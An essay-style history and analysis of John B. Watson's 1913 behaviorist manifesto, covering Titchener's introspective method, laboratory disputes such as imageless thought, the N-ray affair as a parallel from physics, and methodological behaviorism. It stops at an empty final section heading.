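# Watson's 1913 Behaviorist Manifesto and the Case Against Introspective Data

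## Introspective psychology and the occasion of Watson's paper

In 1913, most psychologists defined psychology as the science of mind or consciousness, and their preferred method was introspection, which meant observing and reporting one's own experience. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), the American psychologist John B. Watson proposed that they study behavior instead, aim to predict and control it, and stop treating reports of inner experience as scientific observations. He called this position behaviorism. According to Green's *Introduction to "Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it"* (1997), the school that grew from it dominated much of North American psychology between 1920 and 1960.

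### Introspection as a laboratory procedure

In a laboratory around 1910, introspection meant a procedure with rules, rather than any sort of musing about oneself, as it can in everyday speech. Edward B. Titchener, an English psychologist who ran the laboratory at Cornell University, gave the fullest American account of it. Watson named him as introspection's most valiant American defender. In *A Text-Book of Psychology* (1910), Titchener reduced all scientific observation to two acts, attending to something and recording it. He defined an experiment as an observation that one can repeat, isolate and vary, and he thought introspection met this standard about as well as physics did.

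One of Titchener's examples is a color-matching trial. The observer looks at two paper discs, one a uniform violet and the other half red and half blue. When the second disc spins fast, its halves blend into violet, and the observer adjusts the proportions of red and blue until the two violets match. Observers can repeat the trial as often as they like. They can isolate the colors by working in a room with no others in it, and they can vary the trial by starting once from a mixture that is too blue and once from one that is too red. Titchener remarked that this is hardly different from reading a scale in a physics laboratory.

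Other trials were harder. An observer might sit in a dark, silent room while the experimenter calls out a word, and then have to report what the word does to consciousness: how it strikes them and what ideas it brings up. Putting the experience into words while it is happening adds something new to it. Emotions are even harder to observe, since anger, for example, tends to fade once the observer begins to examine it coolly. Titchener suggested that the observer could stop after the first stage and describe it, then repeat the trial and describe the second stage, and so on until the whole experience was covered. The observer could also wait and describe the experience from memory. He believed that practice helped a great deal, because experienced observers could take mental or even written notes without disturbing what they were observing, much as a histologist writes with one eye at the microscope.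 He also wanted observers to be rested, healthy, free of worry and without a theory to defend.

Introspective reports had to use a particular vocabulary. Titchener held that analysis of experience ends in three kinds of element: sensations, images (the material of memory and imagination) and affections (the material of emotion). He gave every sensation at least four attributes, which were quality (what makes it cold, blue or salt), intensity, clearness (how far it stands out from the rest of consciousness) and duration. A finished description would list the elements present and the attributes of each. Watson parodied such descriptions with an observer who announces "gray sensation number 350", of a certain extent, together with a sensation of cold of a certain intensity. Titchener did not regard his list as final, and he admitted that psychologists disagreed about the attributes even more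 than about the elements.

Observers were trained largely to describe the experience rather than the object. In *The Schema of Introspection* (1912) Titchener discussed what psychologists called the stimulus error, which was attending to the thing presented instead of the sensation. The error does little harm in matching colors, because it hardly matters whether observers think they are matching sensations or pieces of paper, but it matters a great deal in other work. At a meeting of experimental psychologists someone had objected that when an experimenter flashes letters or figures for an instant, observers report things that were never there and miss much of what was. Titchener replied that the objector was committing the stimulus error. The observer's task was to describe the consciousness that the flash produced, and a report could be very wrong about the letters and still describe that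 consciousness accurately. An experimenter therefore could not check an introspective report by comparing it with what had been shown. Titchener agreed that reports could be mistaken and that psychologists had to look for the mistakes, but they had to do so by other means.

Practice also differed between laboratories, above all in the study of thinking. The German psychologist Narziss Ach divided each trial into a fore-period, a main period and an after-period, and had observers describe the first two during the third, while he questioned them continually. The memory researcher Georg Elias Müller considered so much questioning dangerous. Titchener's group at Cornell had mostly come to the same view, and preferred to settle doubtful points by changing the experimental setup. Karl Bühler, who also studied thought, let his observers choose their own words and sometimes warned them against using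 technical terms. Titchener conceded that for thought, unlike sensation or memory, nobody could yet write definite rules for experimenter and observer.

### Structural and functional psychology

Titchener's program, structural psychology, analyzed experience into its elements. In *The Postulates of a Structural Psychology* (1898), he compared it to anatomy, which takes an organism apart to see what it consists of, while physiology asks what the parts do. The experimental psychologist, he wrote, first tries to find "what is there and in what quantity, not what it is there for." Functional psychology asked what mental processes are for. Its best-known statement was *The Province of Functional Psychology* (1907) by James Rowland Angell of the University of Chicago, who described it as "little more than a point of view, a program, an ambition." Where a structural psychologist of sensation would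 count the colors and tones that resist further analysis, a functional psychologist would ask how sensing works in actual life, how it differs in operation from judging or willing, and what it contributes to an organism's adjustment to its surroundings. Angell preferred to study functions because they persist when mental contents change. Nobody has an idea with exactly the same momentary texture twice, he argued, but two ideas of quite different texture can mean the same thing and do the same work. Titchener feared that psychologists who studied function before they had worked out structure would slide back into explaining things by their purposes, and so into philosophy.

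Watson thought structuralism and functionalism had too much in common. Both took consciousness as their subject. Functionalists did not always depend on introspection, and Angell pointed out that many experiments on memory and association largely did without it. But they kept using the same terms as structuralists, such as sensation, perception and emotion. Watson complained that the harder he tried to understand the difference between the schools, the more confused he became.

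### The position of animal researchers

Defining psychology as the science of consciousness put researchers who studied animals in an awkward position, because animals cannot describe their sensations. Titchener answered that an animal's movements are a kind of gesture and so a kind of record. The psychologist should imagine being in the animal's position, find the conditions under which a human being would move in the same general way, and then reconstruct the animal's consciousness from his own, allowing for its simpler nervous system. Titchener thought experimenters could even get an animal to introspect, in this loose sense. He admitted that the method was roundabout and constantly risked misinterpretation. Authorities also disagreed about how much mind to assume in animals. C. Lloyd Morgan held that one should never credit an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account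 for it, whereas Wesley Mills thought psychologists were too ready to adopt simple explanations of animal behavior.

Psychologists also faced the question of which animals had minds. Robert Yerkes, an animal psychologist at Harvard, proposed bodily and behavioral signs of mind, and Margaret Floy Washburn examined the criteria for attributing consciousness in her survey *The Animal Mind*, as *The ontological status of behaviour* recounts. Titchener advised against committing to any single criterion before experimenters had studied how animals adjust to new conditions.

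Watson, who studied animals himself, described how an experimenter might establish what an animal could learn, how it learned, and which stimuli it responded to, yet still feel that his work was unfinished until he had said something about the animal's experience. If the animal had no eyes or taste buds, he would reason that it could not sense color, sweetness, or saltiness, but that since it responded to warmth and touch, its consciousness must consist largely of those sensations. To avoid the charge of treating animals as little humans, he would then add "if it has any consciousness."

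In research on color vision, the extra step of interpreting the animal's experience added little to the experiment. The experimenter trains an animal to choose between two lights, each of a single wavelength, by feeding it at one and punishing it at the other. Once the animal chooses reliably, a conventional psychologist asks whether it sees two colors, as people do, or two grays of different brightness. Watson would ask whether the animal is responding to the difference in wavelength or in intensity. The same control experiments answer both questions, and only the first requires a view about what the animal experiences.

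Watson faced social as well as intellectual pressure. Colleagues used to ask him what his animal work had to do with human psychology, and he admitted that the question embarrassed him because he thought the work was important but could not see much connection. He also remembered a distinguished psychologist inspecting the color apparatus in the attic at Johns Hopkins University and exclaiming, "And they call this psychology!" By 1913 Watson had decided that either psychology must widen its definition to include facts about behavior for their own sake, or the study of behavior must become a separate science.

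### Watson before 1913

Watson came from a poor family in rural South Carolina and took a master's degree at Furman in 1899. *John B. Watson's Classical S–R Behaviorism* (Moore, 2017) dates his arrival at the University of Chicago to the autumn of 1900. He went there to study philosophy but found that he could not understand John Dewey, and moved to experimental psychology under Angell, a leader of the functional psychology that Watson would later criticize. He also studied neurology with Henry Donaldson and Jacques Loeb. In his 1903 dissertation, "Animal Education", Watson found that maze learning in young white rats did not depend on myelination in the brain, the process by which nerve fibers gradually acquire a fatty sheath. He then stayed at Chicago as an instructor, and his teaching followed Wilhelm Wundt, the German pioneer of experimental psychology who had taught Titchener.

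In 1907 James Mark Baldwin, who headed psychology at Johns Hopkins, offered Watson a post, and then a full professorship when Watson hesitated. Watson arrived in the autumn of 1908. Soon afterwards Baldwin had to resign because police had found him in a raid on a brothel. His resignation left Watson, barely thirty, in charge of the department and, as Green notes, of Baldwin's journal *Psychological Review*, one of the most prestigious in the field. Watson openly wanted to use the journal to promote animal psychology to its traditional readers.

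Watson's 1913 paper also describes his fieldwork at the Tortugas, a group of islands off Florida, on birds he had never before seen alive. He watched the group first and individuals later. Then he reared young birds himself to see in what order their inherited behavior appeared and when habits began to form. He had little success controlling the birds because he could not control their food, water, light or company, though he could steer them to some degree by using the nest and the egg or chick as stimuli. Watson offered this work as a model for psychology in general. He would have studied an educated European in the same way, he wrote, but it would have taken him several lifetimes. He acknowledged that his view came from nearly twelve years of experiments on animals, which had left him with "a deep bias on these questions."

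### Earlier objective methods and the Columbia lecture

Watson did not invent the methods he recommended. Wozniak (1997), in *Commentary on "Psychology as the Behaviorist View It"*, traces experiments on behavior back some forty years before the paper. In the early 1870s Douglas Spalding hooded chicks still in the shell, removed the hoods several days after hatching, and recorded the first pecks the chicks aimed by sight, to separate instinct from learning. Charles Darwin shook a box near his infant's face, with and without sweets in it, to learn what startled the child. John Lubbock measured how ants learned new routes and built devices to restrict their paths, which were in effect the first animal mazes. Years before he hired Watson, Baldwin ran a long series of controlled trials on his daughter's reaching to find out how right-handedness develops. He had her seat at the table switched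 halfway through each series, and he and his wife stopped carrying her in their arms until the trials were over, in case the habit favored one hand.

Edward Thorndike's 1898 dissertation brought the study of animal behavior into the psychological laboratory. He timed how long animals took to produce the required response on each trial, which gave a numerical record of learning that other investigators could check by repeating the experiment. Willard Small's rat mazes followed within a few years, and Yerkes and Watson together refined the control of visual stimuli.

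Doubts about consciousness and introspection also predated Watson's paper. William James asked in 1904 whether consciousness exists as a thing, and Knight Dunlap, Watson's colleague at Johns Hopkins, published on the nature and limits of introspection in 1912. Wozniak even says that none of Watson's ideas were new. He argues that psychologists had spent a decade disputing what consciousness was while basing their claim to be an independent science on studying it, and that Watson resolved the dispute by removing consciousness from psychology. In a 1909 letter to Yerkes, Watson had already described his aim as the scientific study of behavior by an objective standard, with no mention of consciousness.

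He made the case in public in 1913, in a lecture at Columbia University in New York, the first of a series there. The text appeared the same year in *Psychological Review*. Watson edited the journal, but in a footnote he credited a colleague, H. C. Warren, with the advice to offer it there. The paper moves quickly and not always in order, and it mixes complaints about particular quarrels in the introspective laboratories with proposals for new research. Five arguments run through it:

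- Introspective findings are not reproducible, because when a second laboratory fails to obtain a result, psychologists blame the observer's training, where a physicist or chemist would blame the apparatus or the materials.
- The basic terms of psychology, such as sensation and feeling, lack agreed meanings.
- Psychologists can leave consciousness out without loss, since assuming its presence or absence in an animal changes neither the problems of behavior nor the experiments that address them.
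- The other natural sciences do without introspection, and psychology needs it no more than physics or chemistry does.
- A science of behavior would be useful to teachers, physicians, lawyers and business people, who get little from the psychology of the laboratories.

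## The charge that introspective findings cannot be reproduced or refuted

In the first of his five arguments, Watson wrote that when two psychology laboratories disagree, "the attack is made upon the observer and not upon the experimental setting." Physicists and chemists, he argued, instead improve their technique until others can obtain the result.

Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

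1. When an observer fails to obtain a published introspective result, its defenders blame the observer's training.
2. They have no way of telling whether an observer is well trained except by whether he obtains the result.
3. So no contrary report can count against the result, because it only shows that the person who made it was badly trained.
4. So when two laboratories disagree, more introspection cannot end the dispute.

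Watson says outright that psychologists blamed the observer when a finding could not be reproduced. He also comes close to saying that their disputes could not end, since he expected psychologists who kept to introspection to still be arguing in two hundred years about whether sounds have extension. He never says how psychologists recognized a trained observer, yet the argument depends on how they did so. If a laboratory can show in some other way that an observer is competent, for example because he makes nearly the same setting every time he matches the same two violets, then his failure to reproduce a finding counts against that finding.

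Today most people would call Watson's target "unfalsifiable". The word is later than his paper and owes its currency to the philosopher Karl Popper, who from the 1930s made it a mark of science that some possible observation would count against its claims. Applied to Watson, it runs together four different charges:

- **Failure to replicate.** Laboratories repeat each other's procedures and get different results.
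- **Immunity to refutation.** Defenders of a result can explain away every contrary report.
- **Dependence on the particular observer.** Results vary with who is introspecting, so a finding may describe one person or the habits of one laboratory.
- **Terms without agreed meaning.** Psychologists use words like "sensation" and "feeling" differently, and so cannot tell whether they disagree about the facts.

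A result can be open to one of these charges and not to the others. A drug trial that fails to replicate is not immune to refutation, since the failure refutes it. A result that nobody can refute may still replicate among the people who believe in it.

### The disputes Watson cites

Watson's readers knew the quarrels he had in mind, and he named several of them only in a footnote.

Watson's example in the main text is clearness in attention. Observers at Cornell reported how distinctly the parts of an experience stood out while they attended to one of them. Many found just two levels, a clear foreground and a dim background, and others found more. Watson complained that your introspection was judged poor if you could not observe three to nine states of clearness, and also if a feeling seemed reasonably clear to you, because "Feelings are never clear." The second complaint was aimed at Titchener,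 who held that affections, unlike sensations, have no clearness. A report of a clear feeling looks like a counterexample to that doctrine, and Watson's point was that nobody at Cornell would take it as one.

The most famous dispute was over imageless thought. Oswald Külpe and his students at Würzburg reported thoughts that contained no images. Margaret Floy Washburn's *Movement and Mental Imagery* gives examples from a list by William James: the awareness that a definite thought has come to a stop, the different awareness that it is complete, and the awareness that one is using the word "man" in a general sense. None of these seems to break down into colors, sounds, tastes, smells or skin sensations. According to Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, Titchener's group at Cornell believed that a well-trained observer who looked hard enough could always find at least a faint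 image, and introspectionists tried for several decades to resolve the matter without success. Angell's *Imageless Thought* described a second, subordinate form of the question, whether a voluntary action needs some sensation or image to set it off or can follow from a pure thought.

In a simple reaction experiment, a person moves a finger as soon as a signal comes, and a clock records the delay. The quarrel about reaction types began in 1888, when Ludwig Lange, who worked in Wundt's laboratory at Leipzig, reported that people react about a tenth of a second faster when they attend to the movement they are about to make than when they attend to the signal. In the 1890s Baldwin found people who were faster when they attended to the signal, and he concluded that people differ in type, some sensory and some motor. Titchener defended the Leipzig result. He thought that people who did not show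 it lacked the disposition or the practice that the experiment required, and Baldwin objected that this amounted to throwing out everyone whose results disagreed. In 1896 Angell and his Chicago colleague Addison Moore reported that unpracticed people varied much as Baldwin said, but that practice moved them toward the Leipzig pattern.

In the complication experiment a pointer sweeps around a dial, a bell rings, and the observer says where the pointer stood at that moment. The apparatus shows where it really stood. Observers are usually wrong, and they often place the sound too early, as if they had heard the bell before it rang. Laboratories obtained errors in different directions and argued about whether the errors came from attention or from the way the eyes followed the pointer. Watson called this "another war of words" about the accuracy of the opponents' introspection.

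These two experiments fit Watson's account of how psychologists argued better than his prediction that the arguments would never end. A clock and a dial provided facts that did not depend on introspection, so Angell and Moore could make some progress with reaction times by varying the amount of practice. Psychologists had nothing similar for imageless thought or the clearness of feelings.

Watson's last group of examples concerns the attributes of sensation. One psychologist would list the attributes of a visual sensation as quality, extension, duration and intensity, another would add clearness, and a third would add order. Watson doubted that any psychologist could write a description of sensation that three others of different training would accept. Psychologists also disagreed about feelings. Some considered them attitudes, some considered them groups of sensations from inside the body,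 and a larger number considered them distinct elements on a level with sensations.

Psychologists could not agree on how many sensations there were. Nahmias (2002), in *Verbal Reports on the Contents of Consciousness*, cites a total of 45,000 distinguishable sensations from Titchener's laboratory and only 12,000 from Külpe's. Such totals depend heavily on what one agrees to count, as Watson pointed out about color. A psychologist might recognize only red, green, yellow and blue, or might count every just noticeable difference in the spectrum as a separate sensation, which makes the number too large to be useful. Two people could see the same colors and still reach very different totals, so the gap between the laboratories is not necessarily a failure to replicate.

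### Titchener's distinction between observation and theory

In a footnote to *On "Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It"*, Titchener (1914) replied that Watson's complaint about attention made "the common mistake of confusing observation with theory." He wrote that if Watson came to Cornell and served as an observer in a study of attention, Watson would have no trouble making the required judgments "after a little practice", though he might still reject Titchener's interpretation of the results.

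An observer who says that a tone became less clear when he turned his attention to a light is reporting an observation, while the claim that clearness is an attribute of every sensation is a theory about many such observations. Many of the disagreements Watson lists seem to be about theory. Two psychologists might describe a tone in the same words and still disagree about whether extension is one of its attributes, just as two botanists might describe a plant identically and put it in different families.

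Titchener also denied that his theory had dictated his observations. Watson had accused him of depriving feelings of clearness to keep them structurally distinct from sensations. Titchener replied that his system would have been much simpler if he could have reduced feelings to bodily sensations, and that he wished he could. If this is true, his observations counted against a theory he wanted to hold, and introspective claims could be refuted within his own laboratory. But this is his own account of his motives, and it gives someone in another laboratory no way to correct him.

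The weak point in Titchener's reply is its appeal to a "little practice". If Watson had practiced until his judgments matched everyone else's at Cornell, he might have learned to notice something he had missed before, or he might have learned what to say. Titchener compared introspective training with the training that physicists and biologists need. The comparison is partly fair, since a beginner at the microscope also has to learn what to look for, but a biology teacher can use a different stain or instrument to check whether the student is seeing a real structure. As Nahmias points out, introspectionists compared an observer's reports with little besides the stimuli and perhaps the reports of others trained in the same laboratory. Observers sometimes knew the hypothesis, and sometimes the only observers were the researcher and his assistants. Titchener worried about the common-sense expectations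 of untrained observers, but not about the expectations that training might produce.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery* says Titchener seems to have had particularly vivid images and firmly believed in their importance for thinking. He had studied the British empiricists at Oxford and knew George Berkeley's argument that nobody can conceive of a general idea, meaning a mental image that stands for a whole kind of thing. His students learned to introspect under him and then reported images in all their thoughts. They may have been right, but they would probably have reported the same thing whether or not imageless thought exists, so their reports are weak evidence against it.

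Titchener supplied an example of the habit Watson complained of. In defense of research on the bodily expression of feeling, he cited a survey by E. Leschke that found substantial agreement in 90 percent of the investigations it covered. Two main sources of error accounted for the rest. Investigators had ignored nervous illness and irregularities of the blood vessels, and the experimenter and observer had inadequate psychological training, an error Titchener marked with an exclamation point.

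Titchener had a better answer to Watson's impatience. He argued that fifty-odd years is not long for an experimental science, and that physicists had been experimenting since the sixteenth century. Psychology also had far fewer researchers. A colleague went through five recent volumes of a bibliography for him and found about 9.5 experimental papers in physics and 44 in chemistry for every one in psychology. Titchener dated the first experimental attempts on judgment to 1901, on imagination to 1902, on conception to 1903 and on reasoning to 1908, so Watson was calling these topics threadbare when psychologists had barely started on them. This is a good reply to the complaint that the disputes had lasted too long, but it leaves open what sort of result would settle one, and more papers from the same laboratories would not necessarily have helped.

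Some later psychologists think Titchener's distinction applies even to imageless thought. Monson and Hurlburt (1993), in *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy*, went back to the original introspections and concluded that observers at Würzburg and Cornell had mostly described the same experience and that only the interpretations differed. *Imageless Thought*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, explains how this could happen. Where one camp reported a thought without images, the other said that the observer could not analyze the thought into images, or that the images were "too faint to describe". If the reanalysis is right, the reports were more reproducible than either Watson or Titchener supposed, and Cornell explained away what its own observers said. But Hurlburt had a stake in this, because he had found what he calls unsymbolized thinking in his own research, and the chapter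 openly sets out to protect that finding from the prejudice against introspection. The blogger found the reinterpretation provocative but thought the discussion of the old studies was "neither scholarly nor theoretically deep", and hoped a historian would test the reinterpretation. It seems best to treat the reanalysis as a plausible suggestion.

### The N-ray affair

Watson overstates the contrast with physics. Physicists also train observers and sometimes blame them when a result can't be reproduced. Nine years before his paper, a dispute in physics was almost entirely about who could see a faint light.

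Early in 1903 René Blondlot, a famous physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new form of radiation he named N-rays after the city and its university. In *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, Hines counts at least 30 papers that confirmed the rays in less than a year, although other laboratories with more sophisticated methods could not find them. The rays were invisible. Experimenters sat in a dark room and judged by eye whether a small spark or a spot of phosphorescent paint became slightly brighter when the rays fell on it.

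Robert Wood, a physicist at Johns Hopkins, visited the laboratory and described the visit in a letter to *Nature* in September 1904, which Hines reprints. In the first experiment, his hosts concentrated the rays on a spark behind ground glass, and the glass was supposed to dim when someone put a hand in the way. Wood saw no change. His hosts told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough, so he proposed that they watch the glass and call out the exact moments when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They got none right. When he held his hand still in the path, they said the glass was alternately brightening and dimming.

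Next they showed Wood an aluminum prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. An observer moved a thin phosphorescent line across the spectrum and noted where it brightened. Wood quietly removed the prism in the dark, but the reported positions of the bright places did not change. The American Physical Society's short history, *September 1904*, adds that Blondlot himself kept insisting that he saw the same pattern. Wood then asked the experimenter and his assistant to tell from the screen whether the prism's edge was to the left or the right. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue.

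A steel file was also supposed to give off N-rays and make a dimly lit clock face easier to see. Wood's colleague said he could see the clock's hands when the file was near his eyes but not when it was taken away. He could see them just as well when Wood secretly substituted a piece of wood of the same size and shape.

Wood was not persuaded by the believers' photographs either, though photographs might seem to take the observer out of the experiment. The spark varied in brightness by about 25 percent, and the experimenter built up the two images, one with the rays and one without, by shifting the plate by hand every five seconds. Since he knew which image he was exposing, he might unconsciously have given one of them slightly longer. Wood suggested a better test using two identical-looking screens, one filled with wet paper, which was supposed to block the rays, and one with dry paper. One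 person would choose a screen and record the choice, and another would expose the plates without knowing which screen was in place.

The French Academy received only one more report confirming the rays in the years after Wood's letter, according to a history of the affair that Hines quotes. Blondlot kept looking for the rays after he retired in 1909.

The experimenters at Nancy had done what Watson accused introspectionists of doing. When Wood failed to see the effect, they blamed his eyes, and when they failed his test, they blamed their tiredness. Neither excuse was absurd, because eyes differ and tired people miss faint lights. But Wood knew where his hand was and the observers did not, so he could compare what they said with what he had done. This gave him an independent check, meaning a way to find out whether someone can detect a thing without relying on that person's word or agreement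 with the finding.

The 30 confirming papers also show that replication can mislead, because trained observers in several laboratories had reproduced an effect that did not exist. Even if Külpe and Titchener had agreed completely about imageless thought, that alone would not have shown that they were right.

A psychologist could apply part of Wood's test to introspection. He could repeat a tone or leave it out without telling the observer, and see whether the descriptions changed. Nahmias notes that Wundt checked whether his observers gave consistent reports of identical stimuli. An observer who fails such a test is unreliable, whatever his training, but one who passes might still misdescribe his experience in the same way every time.

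The rest of the test does not apply to experiences, which are not in the room as N-rays were supposed to be. If Blondlot had claimed only that the screen looked brighter to him, Wood's test with his hidden hand would not have refuted him. Blondlot expected the screen to look brighter, and to him it may well have. Titchener's claims were of this kind, as was his defense of observers who reported letters that nobody had shown them.

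### How much of the argument stands

Watson's charge that introspective results fail to replicate is too broad. Color matches and simple sensory judgments, which made up a good deal of the laboratories' work, can repeat well. The charge is stronger for descriptions of thought and feeling, but even there it is in tension with his complaint about terms. If Cornell and Würzburg meant different things by "image", one could report an image and the other none without contradicting each other, and the apparent failure to replicate might not have been one.

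The complaint about terms is largely correct. Titchener himself wrote in 1912 that the word "introspection" was "highly equivocal", and that the procedure people meant by it might be scientifically illegitimate or even imaginary. But such confusion is not a reason to abandon a method. Psychologists could have agreed on what to count as a separate sensation, much as chemists had to agree on what to count as an element. They would have found it harder to be sure that two people applied an agreed word to the same experience, which is part of the general problem of public evidence.

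Results did depend on the observer, but this is not always a fault, because people may really differ, as Baldwin said about reaction times. People also seem to differ in how often they think without words or images. Hurlburt and Akhter describe a study in which 30 students carried a beeper and noted what they were experiencing when it sounded. The students reported this kind of thinking in 22 percent of the samples. Eight students never reported it, and the highest rate for any student was 80 percent. These figures also rest on introspective reports, so they cannot prove that such reports are accurate. But if people vary anything like this much, two laboratories with a handful of observers each could disagree even though both described their own observers correctly. The difficulty for the early laboratories was that differences in training would have produced the same reports as real differences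 between people.

A joint study might have shown how far the instructions or the theory produced the disagreement between Würzburg and Cornell. Wood had wanted physicists who found N-rays and physicists who did not to run experiments together, as Crémieu and Pender had recently done over another doubtful effect. Observers from Würzburg and Cornell could have exchanged instructions, and a reader who did not know where a report came from could have judged whether it described an image. In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel recommends that psychologists consider introspective training as a possible remedy for undependable reports. Tests like these would be needed to tell whether training had made the reports more accurate or only more alike.

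The most serious charge is that introspective findings cannot be refuted, and it holds in a narrower form than Watson gave it. Some introspective reports can turn out to be wrong, such as that two discs match or that the pointer stood at twelve when the bell rang. The charge holds where a laboratory tells good observers from bad ones only by whether they report the expected experience, and where nobody has another way to check. The clearest case is the faint images in the imageless-thought dispute. A Cornell psychologist could always say that the observer had not looked hard enough, and Hurlburt and Akhter concede that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell an extremely faint image from none. Later experimenters found ways to test some claims about imagery through performance, but on this question Watson's forecast has held up rather well. In 1998 the philosopher Charles Siewert described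 a complicated thought that had struck him, without any words or images, on the way to pay a restaurant bill. William Robinson answered in 2005 that he had had such experiences too, but believed they contained a few silent words and perhaps some imagery.

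## Methodological behaviorism and the demand for public evidence

Two further arguments for keeping experience out of psychology do not depend on disagreement among the introspective laboratories. The first is that researchers can study what an animal or a person does without deciding whether it is conscious. The second is that scientific evidence has to be open to more than one observer, and only the person having an experience can observe it. Both support methodological behaviorism, the rule that psychology's data and aims must concern behavior, whether or not mental states exist.

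### The rule and its neighbors

A psychologist can agree to use only behavioral data without agreeing to study only behavior. For example, a researcher might record nothing but button presses in order to find out how memory works. Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, defines methodological behaviorism only by its data, which must be behavioral "or, at the very least, publicly observable", and reports that nearly all experimental psychologists now accept it. Braat, Engelen and colleagues (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism*, write that most behaviorists hold that psychology is or should become a natural science, that psychologists should study behavior instead of mental phenomena, and that they should use only publicly available evidence. Methodological behaviorists treat these as instructions for research and take no position on whether mental states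 exist. A memory researcher today would accept the instruction about evidence but probably not the one against studying mental phenomena.

Karl Lashley, a psychologist who had worked with Watson, used the term "methodological behaviorism" for a slightly stronger position. Lashley (1923), in *The Behavioristic Interpretation of Consciousness*, found three incompatible positions in behaviorists' writings. Some behaviorists held that conscious experience exists and that others may study it if they like. A second group held that it exists but that no science can deal with it. Lashley called this view methodological behaviorism and found it in Watson's early work. The rest held that conscious experience does not exist, at least not as introspectionists described it. Later writers have defined the term differently. Strapasson and Carrara (2008), in *John B. Watson*, compare Watson's writings with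 four definitions, so whether he was a methodological behaviorist depends partly on which definition one uses.

A methodological behaviorist studying a man with a toothache would record that the man holds his jaw and chews on one side, but would take no position on whether anything hurts. An eliminativist about pain would add that the ache he reports does not exist. Logical behaviorism, often associated with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is a claim about what words mean. On this view, "he has a toothache" means that he is disposed to hold his jaw, groan and call a dentist, so toothaches exist and consist in such dispositions. *Methodological Problems on the Way to Integrative Human Neuroscience* mentions two familiar difficulties, that a Spartan can be in pain without showing it and that a pretender can express an emotion without having it. A logical behaviorist can answer that the Spartan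 has the disposition and is suppressing it, but then has to describe the disposition without mentioning pain or the wish to hide it. Methodological behaviorists avoid these difficulties because they make no claim about what "pain" means.

B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviorist of the generation after Watson, called his own position radical behaviorism. *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior* points out that he accepted private events such as thoughts and feelings. In an excerpt from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, he insisted that "my toothache is just as physical as my typewriter, though not public". But he rejected hidden mental processes as explanations of behavior. Gallistel is referring to this rejection when he describes radical behaviorism as a ban on unobservable processes such as attention and memory.

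Methodological behaviorists also differed over how far a theory could go beyond its data. *Methodological Behaviorism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It* sets out three readings of the rule. On the strictest, psychologists do not mention mental states. On a looser reading, they can use a mental term if they define it completely by some observable procedure, so that "hunger" means only a certain number of hours without food. On the loosest, the definition can be partial, so hours without food are one sign of hunger and the amount of bitter food a rat will tolerate might be another. This reading allows most of cognitive psychology. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* notes, the inner processes that cognitive psychologists hypothesize are public and objective, unlike the private ones that Watson banned.

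### Whether psychology can dispense with consciousness

Watson wrote that one could assume consciousness to be present or absent anywhere in the animal kingdom without affecting the problems of behavior "by one jot or one tittle." But he had to find out by experiment whether a paramecium responds to light, or whether a rat learns a problem faster by working at it five times a day than once. In effect, he held that an assumption matters to the study of behavior only if changing it would change the experiments or the conclusions about behavior drawn from them.

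Watson's best example is the color-vision experiment. In his framing, a psychologist asks whether the trained animal sees two colors or, like a totally color-blind person, two grays, while a behaviorist asks whether it is responding to wavelength or to intensity.

The experimenter has to rule out intensity as the cue. He might keep the wavelengths fixed and vary the intensity of each light, so that the rewarded one is sometimes the stronger and sometimes the weaker. He would need to cover a wide range of intensity ratios, because he does not know at what ratio the two lights affect this animal equally. If the animal chooses correctly throughout, it must be using wavelength. If its choices fall to chance at some ratio, it was relying on intensity.

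The behaviorist's wording also suggests further experiments. Watson wanted to know which wavelengths an animal responds to, how far apart two wavelengths must be in different parts of the spectrum for the animal to tell them apart, and whether it responds to any that the human eye does not. He was as interested in comparing the rat's spectrum with the chick's as with man's. A researcher who starts from his own experience of color might be slower to think of testing ultraviolet light.

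Watson thought his control experiments answered both questions, but they only partly answer the psychologist's. An animal that passes can tell apart lights that a totally color-blind person could not, but it might see quite different colors from the ones a person sees, or have no experience at all. This doesn't matter to the behaviorist, who doesn't ask what the animal experiences. So the example shows that questions about behavior can be answered without considering consciousness, but it gives no reason to ask only those questions.

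Watson compared psychology with biology. After Darwin, he wrote, biologists had valued facts about animals largely for their bearing on human descent, and only later studied inheritance in mice and other species for its own sake. He wanted psychologists to make a similar change and stop judging animal behavior by its bearing on consciousness. But in his account, the biologist who works on coat color in mice still regards human evolution as a special topic "equal in importance with his own." By the same reasoning, a student of behavior could regard experience as a special topic for other researchers to study.

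Titchener replied that even if Watson's program were complete to the last detail, those interested in introspection "would simply start out where Watson had left off." Science, he argued, has no Congregation of the Index, the Catholic body that banned books, to allow one aspect of experience and forbid another. He even expected introspective psychology to gain from better knowledge of the body. He added that it had survived the same attack before, from the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who in the 1830s had rejected introspection and proposed to study mental functions through the bodily organs and conduct.

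Lashley sided with Watson but agreed that methodological behaviorists, having admitted that there are facts of consciousness, have no right to stop others from trying to make a science of them. He compared the methodological behaviorist to the dog in the manger, who cannot eat the hay and will not let the cattle have it. Even if facts of consciousness explain nothing about behavior, Lashley argued, they are still facts, just as Jupiter's gravity is a fact despite being irrelevant to the physiology of digestion.

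Whether a science can predict behavior without referring to consciousness depends on what consciousness is, and Watson did not argue for a view on that. The science can leave consciousness out if experience has no effect on what its owner does, or if it is a bodily process that a physiologist could describe in other terms. If experience is more than a bodily process and affects behavior, a science that leaves it out will eventually make wrong predictions. Watson would not discuss which of these was true because he regarded the mind-body problem as a relic of philosophy. The color experiment cannot settle the question, since an animal could pass it in all three cases.

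In *The Crux of the Psychological Problem*, an early comment on the controversy, Melrose thought the dispute rested on assumptions. Behaviorists defined stimulus and response in physiological terms, which made consciousness irrelevant from the start. Melrose thought this was very weak as theory but that behaviorists had the advantage in practice, because their methods were making progress with animals while their critics could not say how to study thought apart from its expression.

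### Titchener's dilemma

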